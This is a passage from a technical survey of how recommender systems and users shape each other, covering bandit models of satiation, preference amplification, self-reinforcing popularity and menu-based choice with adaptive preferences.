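The product of the system's two growth rates equals its determinant, (−1)(−ρ) − ρa = ρ(1 − a). If a > 1, the product is negative, so one rate is positive and a small displacement grows. At the outer solutions the determinant is ρ(1 − a(1 − y²)), which is 0.61ρ for a = 1.5. Because this is positive and the two rates add up to −(1 + ρ), both rates are negative and small displacements die out.

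This contradicts Theorem 3.2 of Lankireddy and colleagues, which states that every equilibrium is locally stable. The proof mistakenly sets to zero the term for how a change in the estimate alters the recommendations. That term, which is ρa in the two-item case, completes the feedback loop. Without it the determinant would be ρ, which is positive however sharp the recommender is. If the theorem were right, a sharp recommender could leave some users with a stable, balanced taste. Their results on where the equilibria lie do not depend on the theorem.

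Leaving the middle can take a very long time. If ρ = 1, the positive growth rate is √a − 1 on the smooth curve's clock, so a small displacement grows like t raised to the power √a − 1. Tenfold growth then takes about 260 times as many rounds at a = 2, and about 28,000 times as many at a = 1.5. Most of the change in a user therefore happens early, while the steps are large, and a platform that watched established users for a month might see no movement. Growth is slow because β shrinks like 1/t and because the estimate, an average of all past ratings, also moves in ever smaller steps. If each item moved taste by a constant fraction, taste would quickly catch up with the recommendations, but the estimate behind them would still change slowly. A small displacement would then grow roughly like t raised to the power a − 1, so tenfold growth at a = 2 would still take ten times as many rounds. To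 remove the slowdown, the service would also have to give recent ratings more weight than old ones.

The value of ρ does not affect where the resting points are. In simulations with a three-item catalogue, Lankireddy and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 and then to 10. Taste followed very different paths but settled at the same point.

### Larger catalogues

The threshold of 1 applies when the items are at +1 and −1. If the comedy and the drama were at +0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 4, because it is reached when *a* times the square of the items' distance from the middle equals 1. A platform's sharpness setting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different its items are.

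Lankireddy and colleagues prove that any catalogue has only one equilibrium if a < 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of item features can stretch a vector. For the items at ±1, this gives exactly a < 1. With other catalogues, tastes can still converge to a single point when a is well above the bound. One of their examples has items at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a hybrid at about (0.71, 0.71), and the formula again guarantees a single equilibrium only for a < 1. Yet three simulated users with different starting tastes all ended at the same point at a = 7, and at different points at a = 8.

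Other models of the loop also tip. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues that is the most similar to the two-item case. In that model, one user chooses whether to click on articles from the two extremes of a topic. Recommendations based on the user's past behaviour made opinions more extreme, and extreme opinions raised engagement. Lankireddy and colleagues report that, in the same model, less randomness in the recommendations tends to make them more effective and opinions more polarised. In *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026), the threshold is a value of the recommended position. Below it there is a single state in which everyone agrees and nobody's opinion changes, and above it there are two more.

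### Several users and one model

A real service fits one model to many people. Lankireddy and colleagues describe each user by a short list of features, such as age or location, from which the system predicts taste. One user arrives per round, and only that user's taste changes. If there are as many independent features as users, the system can fit each user separately, and the single-user results hold for everyone.

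With low sharpness (more exploration), all users then drift to the same point, because near-random recommendations pull each of them towards the middle of the catalogue. They become alike, but each keeps broad tastes. High sharpness (more exploitation) sorts users into groups, each attached to one item, which narrows individual tastes and can polarise the population. Neither setting preserves the initial differences between users, because nothing in the model pulls them back towards their original tastes.

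With few features, the system can also make different users' tastes identical. In one simulation, with a = 12, two users had features (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third user's taste became identical to the first's when the third user's features were (0.9, 0.1), and to the second's when they were (0.1, 0.9). Frequent visits can prevent this. A user with features (0.99, 0.01) ended up with the same taste as the user at (1, 0) when making 2% of all visits, but developed a different taste when making 49%. So a newcomer or a rare visitor may acquire the taste of whichever regular user has the most similar features.

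In a simulation of 100 users with random features, about 70 came to prefer the same item. Lankireddy and colleagues then restricted the features in a way that a service could copy by adding a constant 1 to every user's list of features. They prove that the system can then predict every user correctly, however many there are, but one way this can happen is that all users end up with the same taste. That is roughly what happened in the simulation, where all 100 users came to prefer the same item and the model became accurate because their tastes had become more alike. The claim that such outcomes are stable relies on the faulty proof of Theorem 3.2, so the simulations are better evidence when there are many users.

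### Interest that runs away

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study how a person's interest in an item changes if a system keeps showing it. They model interest as a number with no upper or lower limit and say that it *degenerates* if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. In weak degeneracy, interest may keep returning towards that value, while in strong degeneracy it moves away permanently.

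Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that, for some level of interest, the next showing has some chance of raising interest at or above that level and some chance of lowering interest at or below it. An interest that rises or falls by the same amount on the toss of a fair coin meets this requirement, although nothing reinforces it. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and a minimum average change at the extremes. Once interest is high enough, it must rise on average by more than some fixed amount per showing, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by more than that amount.

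Their simulations use a rule that can produce this push. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in the item. A click adds δ to μ and a missed click subtracts it. At μ = 0, clicks and missed clicks are equally likely. At μ = 2, the chance of a click is 88%, so with δ = 0.01 interest rises by about 0.0076 per showing on average, which makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item must go to plus or minus infinity. That is true if δ is positive, but they draw δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For about half the items δ is negative, so a click lowers interest, much as in satiation, and interest keeps returning towards zero.

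They compared five recommenders, each showing 5 of 100 items per round for 5,000 rounds:

- The "optimal oracle" knows every δ and shows the items with the highest. It drove interests away from their starting points fastest, by a wide margin.
- The "oracle" knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the top five. It came second.
- Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that ranks items by random draws from the click rates that fit its data, came third, and a version of UCB came fourth. Both soon served little besides the five items that clicks reinforced most.
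- Random recommendation was slowest, but interests still ran away.

Exploration therefore only delays degeneration here, and a little of it can even speed degeneration up. This happened when a small amount of noise was added to the oracle's rankings, because the noise brought in items with a higher δ that the oracle had not been recommending. Degeneration slowed down again only as the noise grew.

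Adding new items helps more. To show no item more than 100 times, a service that shows five items a round needs a new item every 20 rounds for as long as it runs. If the catalogue grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of rounds, repeats of some items will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Over 10,000 rounds, though, slower growth was enough for some systems. When the catalogue grew with the square root of time, interests stopped degenerating under random recommendation and almost stopped under UCB, which has to try every unseen item first. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time, and under the two oracles interests degenerated at every growth rate tested.

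That remedy depends on items being independent, so that watching one comedy does not affect interest in the next. If every comedy raises the viewer's liking for comedy in general, a steady supply of new comedies does not help. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, but no service can keep adding new genres at a constant rate. When they applied their models to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the results were inconclusive and varied with the measure of interest.

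### Estimates that never catch up

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that treating items as independent ignores the basis of collaborative filtering, which uses a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation and scores item x as s = ⟨u, x⟩, where u is its estimate of the user. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and it chooses recommendations using a softmax over the scores. After each response, it adjusts u to fit that response.

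The user's actual chance of liking the item is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

actual chance = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and α is the distance between the prediction and certainty. With γ = 0.5, an item with a score of 0.7 has a predicted chance of 67% and an actual chance of 83%. At a score of −0.7, the predicted chance is 33% and the actual chance is 17%. The gap is close to zero for strong likes and dislikes, on the assumption that people with firm opinions hardly change them.

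Since the user liked the first item more than predicted, the system raises the item's score. But the same formula applies to the new score, so the actual chance is again above the prediction. On average, each update adds to u a sum of terms c⟨u, x⟩x, one for every item x, with every c positive. The inner product of this sum with u is Σ c⟨u, x⟩², which is positive for any nonzero u as long as the items span all the feature dimensions. So, on average, u gets longer at every step. The only resting point is u = 0, where the system gives every item a 50% chance, and any displacement from it grows. This is true at every sharpness, including when recommendations are purely random.

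This model's conclusion is close to its assumption. Its formula defines the user's taste relative to the system's estimate and always places it further out, whereas Lankireddy and colleagues give the user a taste of her own, which the estimate can reach. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show whether real people's tastes lie beyond the system's predictions in this way. A length that rises at every step may still level off, for instance if the system's learning rate shrinks fast enough.

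A second result, that the score of every item moves away from zero, is proved only when there are as many feature dimensions as items, so the proof does not cover the simulations, which have 15 dimensions and 100,000 synthetic items. In those simulations, the predicted chances still drifted on average towards 1 for liked items and 0 for disliked ones, and runs that started from real film and song ratings showed a similar pattern. Sharper recommendation concentrated faster on the items that had matched the user at the start. Even when a rare type of content made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, its share of recommendations kept rising among users already inclined towards it.

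Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment at Facebook. They selected users for whom borderline nudity, which did not break the platform's rules, had made up on average over 25% of the videos they saw in a week. For half of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Each group had about 37,000 users. Compared with the other group, the treated group saw less and less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests the recommender had been showing these users more of it than suited them. It does not show that their taste had changed, because the researchers did not give both groups the same recommendations afterwards, as Hohnhold and colleagues did with ads.

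### Why random recommendation has opposite effects

| | Lankireddy and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Kalimeris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves taste | Being shown an item | In the simulations, the user's own click or missed click | A built-in gap between taste and prediction |
| Are items related? | Yes, through their features | No | Yes, through their features |
| Long-run taste | A point between the items on offer | No limit, if clicks reinforce interest | No stable resting point |
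| Effect of purely random recommendation | Taste moves to the middle of the catalogue | Runaway continues, more slowly | Amplification continues |

Whether the recommender can prevent narrowing depends mostly on the first row. Ana, for example, mildly likes comedy and mildly dislikes drama, and her service shows her both at random. Under the attraction rule, each drama pulls her taste back towards the middle, and only a sharp enough policy can outweigh that pull. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule with a positive δ, she usually ignores the drama, and ignoring it lowers her interest further. The recommender then controls only how fast her taste reaches an extreme, unless it stops showing her the items altogether.

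## What can a recommender learn when the form of the response is known?

The bandits in the previous section had no model of how users respond to what they see. In the models below, the designer specifies the form of that response, for example that enjoyment falls with repetition and recovers with rest, and the learner has to estimate only the parameters, such as how quickly enjoyment falls. The learner also has to plan, because the item with the highest reward tonight may reduce the reward on every later night. The best single item is therefore a poor benchmark, and much of this work compares the learner with a good sequence of items. Depending on the response, such a sequence may rotate through the catalogue or repeat one item throughout.

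### Satiation and the value of rotation

Kleinberg and Immorlica's *Recharging Bandits* (2018) studies items whose expected payoff rises with the time since their last use. It assumes the payoff is concave, meaning each extra round of rest adds no more than the one before.

Rotating through K identical items of this kind is the best plan. An item's delay is the number of rounds since its last use. Leaving aside first uses, the delays of one item over T rounds add up to at most T, so the delays of all K items add up to at most KT. That total is spread over T uses, so the average delay is at most K. With a concave payoff, uneven delays earn no more than equal delays with the same average. So no schedule beats a delay of K every time, which is what rotation gives.

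Without concavity, rotation can fail completely. Suppose three items A, B and C each pay 1 only after at least three rounds of rest, and otherwise pay nothing. Rotation gives each item only two rounds of rest, so it earns nothing. The cycle A, B, C, C earns 1 in half of all rounds, because A and B rest long enough to pay, although C never does. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) lists among the limits of Kleinberg and Immorlica's model that it excludes such thresholds.

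When items differ, finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, even for a planner who knows every payoff, so a fast exact method probably does not exist. For concave payoffs, Kleinberg and Immorlica's planner can get arbitrarily close to the best long-run average, though getting closer takes more computing. Always choosing the item with the highest current payoff achieves at least half of the best total. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) drops the concavity assumption and still guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best average, about 63%, up from an earlier guarantee of 25%.

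Papadigenopoulos and colleagues begin with an easier problem that ignores clashes between items. The solution assigns a "critical delay" to every item used, with at most one exception, and repeating each item at exactly that interval would earn at least as much as any real schedule. Real schedules usually can't do this because items fall due at the same time. For example, an item due every second round and another due every third will eventually clash, even though together they would fill only five-sixths of the rounds. The algorithm therefore staggers the items at random and picks among those that are due. If the payoffs are unknown, it first uses some rounds to estimate them. This version has provably sublinear regret, but only relative to the same algorithm with known payoffs, so it is guaranteed only about 63% of the best possible reward.

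In recharging bandits, one evening off has the same effect after a single episode as after a week-long binge. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let satiation build up. They use the rule given earlier, new s = δ(s + x) with enjoyment a − κs, plus random noise. For the series with a = 8, κ = 2 and δ = 1/2, long-run enjoyment per evening is:

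| Schedule | Enjoyment |
|---|---|
| The same series every evening | 6.00 |
| Two such series in alternation | 7.33 |
| Three such series in rotation | 7.71 |

Any two showings of the same series, d evenings apart, reduce total enjoyment by κδ^d. This loss is largest for close repeats, so a good schedule spreads them out. Leqi and colleagues prove that, without noise, rotation is optimal for identical items. A greedy recommender then finds the rotation without planning or knowing a, κ or δ, because the most rested item always gives the most enjoyment.

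Greedy choice can fail when items differ. Suppose the alternative to the series is a quiz show that never becomes tiresome but gives only 5.9. The series gives more than that every evening, even to someone who watches nothing else, so a greedy recommender never shows the quiz. But alternating the two gives the series time to recover, and the average is then (7.33 + 5.9)/2 ≈ 6.62 per evening, compared with 6 for the series alone.

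Leqi and colleagues find such schedules by planning a few rounds ahead. In a test with five items and 30 rounds, computing the best full schedule took 1,610 seconds. Planning between 1 and 15 rounds ahead took under two seconds and gave a similar total reward.

Their learning algorithm has three stages:

1. It shows each item many times in a row. For 1,000 rounds and five items, this takes about 100 rounds, or 20 consecutive showings of each item.
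2. It estimates δ and κ by fitting a straight line. With consecutive showings, each drop in enjoyment below the first showing equals δ times the previous drop, plus κδ, plus noise.
3. It plans with the estimates in blocks of w rounds.

Regret grows no faster than about √K × T^(2/3) × log T. It is measured against the best plan for the next w rounds, starting from the state the learner has left the user in. If the learner has already made a user tired of a song, the benchmark plan also starts with that user tired of it, so the regret leaves out part of the damage. The method also has to bore users deliberately to measure how fast they get bored. It treats items as independent, so it assumes that a diner who is tired of one pizzeria is as keen as ever on the next.

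### An unseen willingness to engage

In the model of general willingness by Khosravi and colleagues, a user with willingness q clicks on item i with probability q × r_i. Each time the item is shown, q moves a fraction λ of the way towards the item's level, b_i. The system can record clicks but cannot observe q. For example, a clickbait headline might have r = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and solid content r = 0.6 and b = 1, with q starting at 1 and λ = 0.1.

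| Policy | Chance of a click in round 1 | Long-run clicks per round |
|---|---|---|
| Only clickbait | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Alternate, clickbait first | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Only solid content | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Clickbait gets fewer clicks per showing from the eighth round on, but its running total stays ahead through round 15, so a test of the two policies that stopped after 15 showings per user would lead to the wrong choice. Even a perfect planner with a fixed number of rounds would show clickbait in the last seven, because too few rounds remain for the damage to outweigh the extra clicks.

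Here the solid item alone beats any mixture, but a less harmful clickbait item would change that. With b = 0.6 instead of 0.3, showing it one time in four earns about 0.609 clicks per round, against 0.600 for solid content alone and 0.54 for clickbait alone. If willingness changes either very slowly or completely in one step, a mixture of two items beats both of them exactly when

r_1b_2 + r_2b_1 > 2 × (the larger of r_1b_1 and r_2b_2).

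The left side is large when one item is good at getting clicks and the other at restoring willingness. Khosravi and colleagues use an extreme pair, with (r, b) equal to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Repeating the first item destroys willingness, and nobody clicks on the second, so neither item alone gets clicks in the long run. With λ = 1, alternating them gets a click every other round.

The usual bandit algorithms fail on such pairs. Khosravi and colleagues prove that any algorithm with sublinear regret against the best single item has, in some cases, linear regret against the best sequence. Such an algorithm chooses one item almost all the time, while the best sequence needs two.

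To plan a sequence, the learner needs r and b separately, although it sees only clicks that depend on q × r. The solution is to control q by repetition:

1. Show the item with the highest b until q is close to 1. With λ = 0.1, it takes 26 showings of the solid item to raise q from 0.3 to 0.95.
2. Show the item under test once. The chance of a click is now almost exactly r. Repeat both steps until the average is precise enough.
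3. Show the item under test over and over until q is close to its b. The click rate is then v = r × b, so b is v/r. For the clickbait, this gives 0.27/0.9 = 0.3.
4. Compute a good sequence from the estimates and follow it.

The learner does not need to know in advance which item has the highest b. It can prepare the user with randomly chosen items and learn every r and b up to a common factor, which cancels out in planning. But to find out how far the user's willingness falls, it has to show them clickbait until they stop responding.

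How fast it can learn depends on λ. For K items and T rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors, the results are:

| Change in willingness | λ | Regret grows like | What makes learning possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1/T² or less | √(KT) | q barely moves, so a standard adversarial bandit algorithm is enough |
| Middle | Fixed, between 0 and 1 | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | Repetition resets q, which separates r from b |
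| Fast | Within about 1/√T of 1 | K√T | Almost only the last item matters, so the best plan needs at most two items |

In the fast case, the learner can treat each pair of items as a single arm. It tests pairs in long batches, because every switch between pairs wastes part of a measurement.

The slow guarantee weakens as λ rises from 1/T² towards 1/T, and the middle one weakens as λ falls towards 1/T. When λ is about 1/T, no algorithm with sublinear regret is known, because willingness changes too much to ignore but too slowly to measure in time. A learner can still earn about 63% of the best total by finding the item with the highest r, because willingness never falls below (1 − 1/T)^t after t rounds, which averages about 63% over the whole period.

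Most of these results assume that the platform knows roughly how fast willingness changes, which it could estimate from experiments like those on ad blindness. If it does not, Khosravi and colleagues still obtain sublinear regret when two items differ enough in b, or when λ lies outside a certain range. They describe their algorithms as robust to noise in the state, but noise of typical size σ adds σT to the regret, so if σ is fixed, the bound on the loss per round no longer goes to zero.

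### When past success attracts the next user

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences*, study the opposite kind of response. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks item i with a probability proportional to F(S_i + θ_i), where S_i is the number of past users the item has satisfied, θ_i is its head start, and F is an increasing function. For instance, someone choosing a film to rent may prefer one with 500 good reviews to one with 10.

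If F rises steeply enough that the infinite sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is finite, then after some point every user picks the same item. Otherwise, such a monopoly is not certain to form.

Zhou and colleagues prove this by giving each item its own clock, which rings whenever the item satisfies a user. After n rings, the average wait for the next one is 1/(μF(n + θ)), where μ is the item's chance of satisfying someone who picks it. The order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the order of successes in the original model. If the sum is finite, the waits shrink fast enough for a clock to ring infinitely many times in a finite time. When the first clock does so, the others have rung only finitely often, so from some point on every success belongs to that clock's item.

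For two items that satisfy 50% and 30% of the people who pick them, the long run looks like this:

| F(x) | Sum of 1/F(i) | What users end up choosing |
|---|---|---|
| √x | Infinite | 62.5% choose the better item, 37.5% the worse |
| x | Infinite | The better item's share approaches 100%, but users never stop choosing the other |
| x² | About 1.64 | One item takes over, and it may be the worse one |

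When F(x) = x, the case in the middle row, every item keeps a positive share only if all the items are equally good. On the clock's time scale, an item's successes grow like e^(μs) after time s, so even a small advantage in μ eventually gives one item almost all the successes. Zhou and colleagues instead expect every item to keep a positive share in this case, as in Pólya's urn.

The platform in this model can't choose for the user, but it can pay people to pick a particular item, for example with a coupon. Zhou and colleagues use three phases:

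1. Pay for the item with the fewest successes until every item has about log T of them.
2. Pay for the item with the best success rate until it accounts for at least half of all successes.
3. Stop paying, and let its popularity do the rest.

If F grows like x^α with α above 1, both the regret and the expected total payment grow only like log T, so going from a thousand users to a million would roughly double the expected payment. The platform needs to pay users only while the promoted item is starting to take over. The second and third phases don't require that item to be the best one, so a platform could use the same method to make whichever item it preferred dominant.

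In one simulation with α = 1.5, the items again satisfied 50% and 30% of users, but the worse one had a head start of 100 to 1. Without a payment, the first user would therefore pick the worse item 99.9% of the time. Regret grew linearly with no payments or with payments only in the first phase, but logarithmically when payments continued through the second phase.

The low cost of this steering depends on the strong assumption that each payment makes the user pick the promoted item more than half the time, however popular its rivals have become. Zhou and colleagues assume that a coupon of fixed value has more effect as good reviews accumulate. If its effect were fixed, a rival's large head start could make the coupon useless.

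In *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018), the platform has more control and less information. It decides what each new user sees but doesn't know what that user likes. The chance that the next user likes item i is proportional to (S_i + θ_i)^α. A news site whose liberal articles do well, for instance, will attract more liberal readers. A user shown an item they don't like gives no reward.

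UCB1, which has sublinear regret when rewards are fixed, can fail permanently here. If the first few users who see the best item happen not to like it, UCB1 tries it again at longer and longer intervals. Meanwhile, the other items collect successes and attract their own fans, so each new trial of the best item is less likely to succeed than the last. Shah and colleagues prove that, for every α above zero, there is a positive probability that the best item never earns any reward, so the expected regret is linear.

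Exploring at random for longer still gives linear regret when α is above 1, because popular items pull ahead during the exploration. Balanced Exploration avoids this by repeatedly showing the item with the fewest successes until every item has slightly more than log T successes. The platform then shows only the item that reached that threshold in the fewest showings. This keeps the audience mixed until the platform has enough data to choose which users to attract.

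Weak reinforcement can cause more regret than strong reinforcement because the rivals' early successes keep attracting users for longer. By the time the platform has identified the best item, each rival has roughly log T successes. After t more rounds, the share of users who still come for the rivals is about (log T / t)^α. Summed over T rounds, this gives a regret of about T^(1−α) × (log T)^α for α below 1, and no algorithm can do better in general. For α = 1 or more, Balanced Exploration reduces regret to a power of log T.

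In both models each person visits once, so reinforcement acts through a stream of different users. When one item takes over, successive users make the same choice. This is homogenisation if their tastes would otherwise have differed, and it can happen without any individual's taste narrowing. The same mathematics would apply if the stream were repeated visits by one person, as in the example of Ana's comedies, but that reading would need different evidence. People's tendency to follow good reviews does not show that watching a comedy makes someone like comedies more.

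### One model for boredom and attachment

Satiation and reinforcement need not be separate models. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, describe the user's hidden state by a list of numbers x and each item by a list of features u. Apart from noise,

new x = Ax + Bu, reward = ⟨u, Cx⟩,

where A, B and C are matrices that the learner doesn't know. A governs how the state fades, B how an item changes it, and C how much a user in a given state enjoys an item. Because items share the state, a comedy can change the appetite for every other comedy, which rebounding bandits do not allow.

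The smallest case needs only one number, x, which is positive when the user is in the mood for comedy and negative when the user wants drama. Let u be +1 for a comedy and −1 for a drama, and let the reward be u × x. After each item, x becomes 0.9x + cu. In the long run, the average reward per round is:

| Response | Always comedy | Always drama | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment, c = +0.1 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
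| Boredom, c = −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0.05 |

Alternating is the best long-run plan under boredom, and repetition is the best under attachment. Reversing one sign turns the best of the three plans into the worst. Under attachment, if the user starts with no preference, the recommender does equally well by repeating only comedy or only drama.

The learner estimates how past items affect the current reward, so it can discover the sign from data. The earlier algorithm in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) shows items at random, estimates these effects, and then follows a fixed sequence to the end. Its regret grows like T^(2/3). Hwang and colleagues reduce this to about √T. Over a million rounds, these rates give regret of 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

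They do this by treating a block of consecutive items as a single action. The algorithm can ignore the first part of each block, where earlier items still affect the user's responses. Because the user's memory of those items fades, it can learn from the rest almost as though the block had started with a fresh user. After every block it updates its estimates and picks the next block as UCB1 picks an arm, by expected reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In simulations, it beat the earlier algorithm by more when memory faded by only about 5% per round.

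The proof requires the effect of every item to fade, which rules out Pólya's urn, where early choices have a permanent effect. It also assumes that a computer can find the best block exactly, although the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length. The benchmark is the best sequence fixed in advance, but a recommender that adjusted to the user's responses might get more reward. The experiments used only synthetic users with four hidden numbers.

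In these models, a recommender earns more reward by varying its items when using an item lowers its later payoff, or when another item restores the willingness that the first uses up. It earns more by repeating an item when each success makes the next more likely. Real users may respond in both ways, tiring of a show within days while growing fonder of its genre over months. The plan with the highest reward could then be to rotate shows within one genre. A count of titles would show plenty of variety, even as the user's taste in genres narrowed.

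## How is the learning problem posed when users pick from a menu and the rule of their taste is unknown?

Most of the models above assume a known form for the user's response, and many let the system decide which item the user gets. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022), the user instead picks from a menu, and the rule that links past picks to present taste is unknown and can take many forms. Choosing a benchmark is much of the difficulty, because even a recommender that knows the user's taste exactly cannot match several natural ones.

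### What happens in a round

There are n items, and each menu holds k of them. A round has four steps:

1. The recommender shows a menu of k different items.
2. The user picks one. If v is the user's memory vector, the preference model gives each item i a score f_i(v), and the chance of picking i is f_i(v) divided by the total score of the items on the menu.
3. The recommender sees the pick and receives that item's reward for the round.
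4. The pick enters the user's memory vector.

Scores lie between a minimum λ > 0 and 1. A user choosing between an item with a score of 0.6 and one with a score of 0.2 picks the first 75% of the time. An item's score can fall as its share of memory rises, which models boredom, or rise with it, which models attachment. The model also allows effects between items, such as a run of horror films raising the scores of comedies.

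The 2022 model uses uniform memory, in which every past pick counts equally. Agarwal and Brown's later paper also allows discounted memory, which multiplies the weight of each old pick by a factor γ every round. If Ana has picked a comedy, another comedy and then a drama, comedy's share of her uniform memory is 2/3. With γ = 1/2, the three picks weigh 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so comedy's share is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) picks carry most of the weight. The recommender is given γ and a record of every pick, so it can compute the memory vector, but it is not given the functions f_i.

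This model leaves out some of the user responses described in earlier sections. Seeing an item without picking it does not change Ana's memory, so mere exposure has no effect. She also has to pick something every time, so the model cannot represent a general loss of willingness to engage.

Rewards can change in any way, as in an adversarial bandit. They could be the advertising income from each item rather than a measure of Ana's enjoyment. Her taste affects what she picks, but not the platform's reward for each pick. The 2022 version also requires the recommender to keep the entropy of the user's picks over the whole period above a set level.

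The benchmark is the best fixed distribution over items in a set S. A distribution x would earn Σ_i x_i r_t(i) in round t, where r_t(i) is the reward of item i in that round. Regret is the benchmark's total reward over all rounds minus the recommender's.

### What a menu can bring about

When the menu has only one item (k = 1), the user must take it, and the problem is an ordinary adversarial bandit. With larger menus, the recommender cannot force a choice. If a user likes all items equally, an item that appears on every menu gets only 1/k of the picks on average. Suppose that item gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. Choosing it every time would yield T over T rounds, but the recommender can expect at most T/k, so any algorithm's regret against the best single item grows linearly in T.

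Suppose Ana's service has four genres (comedy, drama, horror and documentary) and shows two each evening. If v is comedy's share of her past picks, let comedy's score be (1 + v)/2 and every other genre's score 1 − v/2. The service can get the most comedy picks by putting comedy on every menu:

| Comedy's share of past picks | Comedy's score | Score of each other genre | Most that comedy can get tonight |
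|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |

When the user's memory vector is v, each menu produces one distribution of picks, and choosing among menus at random produces averages of these. Agarwal and Brown call the set of all these distributions the instantaneously realisable distributions, or IRD(v). This set changes with the user's memory. The distributions that belong to IRD(v) for every possible v are the everywhere instantaneously realisable distributions, or EIRD. In the example, a distribution with 40% comedy belongs to IRD(v) when v is 1/2 or 1 but not when v is 0, so it is not in EIRD.

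### The menu-time test

The 2022 algorithm checks whether a distribution x is in IRD(v) by listing every menu and looking for a suitable mixture. With 1,000 items and menus of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ menus. The later paper by Agarwal and Brown replaces the list with a test that needs only one number per item.

Let z_K be the probability of showing menu K, and let S_K be the total score of its items. Item i's share of the picks is f_i times the sum of z_K/S_K over the menus that contain i. Dividing by f_i gives

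x_i/f_i = the sum of z_K/S_K over menus containing i.

This cannot exceed W, the same sum over all menus. Adding x_j/f_j over all items counts every menu k times, because every menu has k items, so the total is kW. An achievable distribution must therefore satisfy, for every item,

μ_i = k(x_i/f_i) / Σ_j(x_j/f_j) ≤ 1.

The quantity μ_i, called the item's menu time, is roughly how often the item has to be on the menu. If μ_i = 1, the item has to be on every menu. Menu times add up to k. Agarwal and Brown also prove the converse: if no menu time exceeds 1, some mixture of menus produces x, and a fast algorithm finds it.

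Take a target of 40% comedy and 20% for each other genre:

| Ana's history | Comedy's menu time | Menu time of each other genre | Achievable tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| No comedy | 1.14 | 0.29 | No |

After the all-comedy history, the service can show comedy with drama 60% of the time and horror with documentary 40% of the time. Comedy's score is twice drama's, so users pick it from two-thirds of the menus the two share. Comedy therefore gets 40% of all picks, and drama, horror and documentary get 20% each. To get the same split after a history without comedy, the service would have to put comedy on 114% of the menus, which is impossible.

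Running the test at every history gives all of EIRD for this example. Comedy's share x_1 can be at most 1/3, and each other genre's share can be at most 1/2 − x_1/4. If scores were all equal and never changed, EIRD would contain every distribution in which no item has a share of more than 1/k.

### Benchmarks that no recommender can match

The standard adversarial benchmark takes the learner's actual history as given. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) instead proposes *policy regret*, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned from another sequence of actions, including any change in the adversary's responses.

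No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the adversary's memory is unlimited. Suppose a learner plays some action in the first round with probability p > 0. If it does, it suffers a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it never suffers any loss. Its expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while repeating any other action from the start would have led to no loss. Its standard regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss given the actual history. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of recent actions, the learner can repeat each action for a long batch of rounds so that the effects of earlier actions pass. An algorithm with standard regret of about √T then has policy regret of about T^(2/3).

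A natural benchmark in the menu problem is the best fixed menu distribution, which chooses menus with the same probabilities in every round. Users with uniform memory cause similar difficulty for this benchmark because they never forget. Agarwal and Brown prove that sublinear regret against it is then impossible, even if the recommender knows the preference model and every score is a linear function of one item's share.

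In their construction, menus hold two items. Apart from a small minimum, item b's score is b's share of past picks, item c's score is c's share, and every other item, including a, has a score of 1 minus b's share. For the first two-thirds of the rounds, let a and b pay 0.1 each and everything else nothing. After that, either all payments stop, or c pays 1, b pays 0 and every other item costs 1. (Shifting and rescaling would bring these rewards back between 0 and 1.) The approximate totals are:

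| Menus shown | If payments stop | If c starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| a and b throughout | 0.067T | −0.1T |
| b and c throughout | 0.033T | 0.2T |
| a and b at first, then the best available | 0.067T | 0.067T |

If a recommender starts with a and b, the user's memory holds almost no picks of c by the last third. The user then rarely picks c, and too few rounds remain to build up its share. To prepare for c, the recommender must get the user to pick it in a fixed fraction of the early rounds, but this leads to a loss linear in the number of rounds if rewards later stop. The recommender must choose between these approaches before it can observe whether rewards continue, and by then it is too late to switch.

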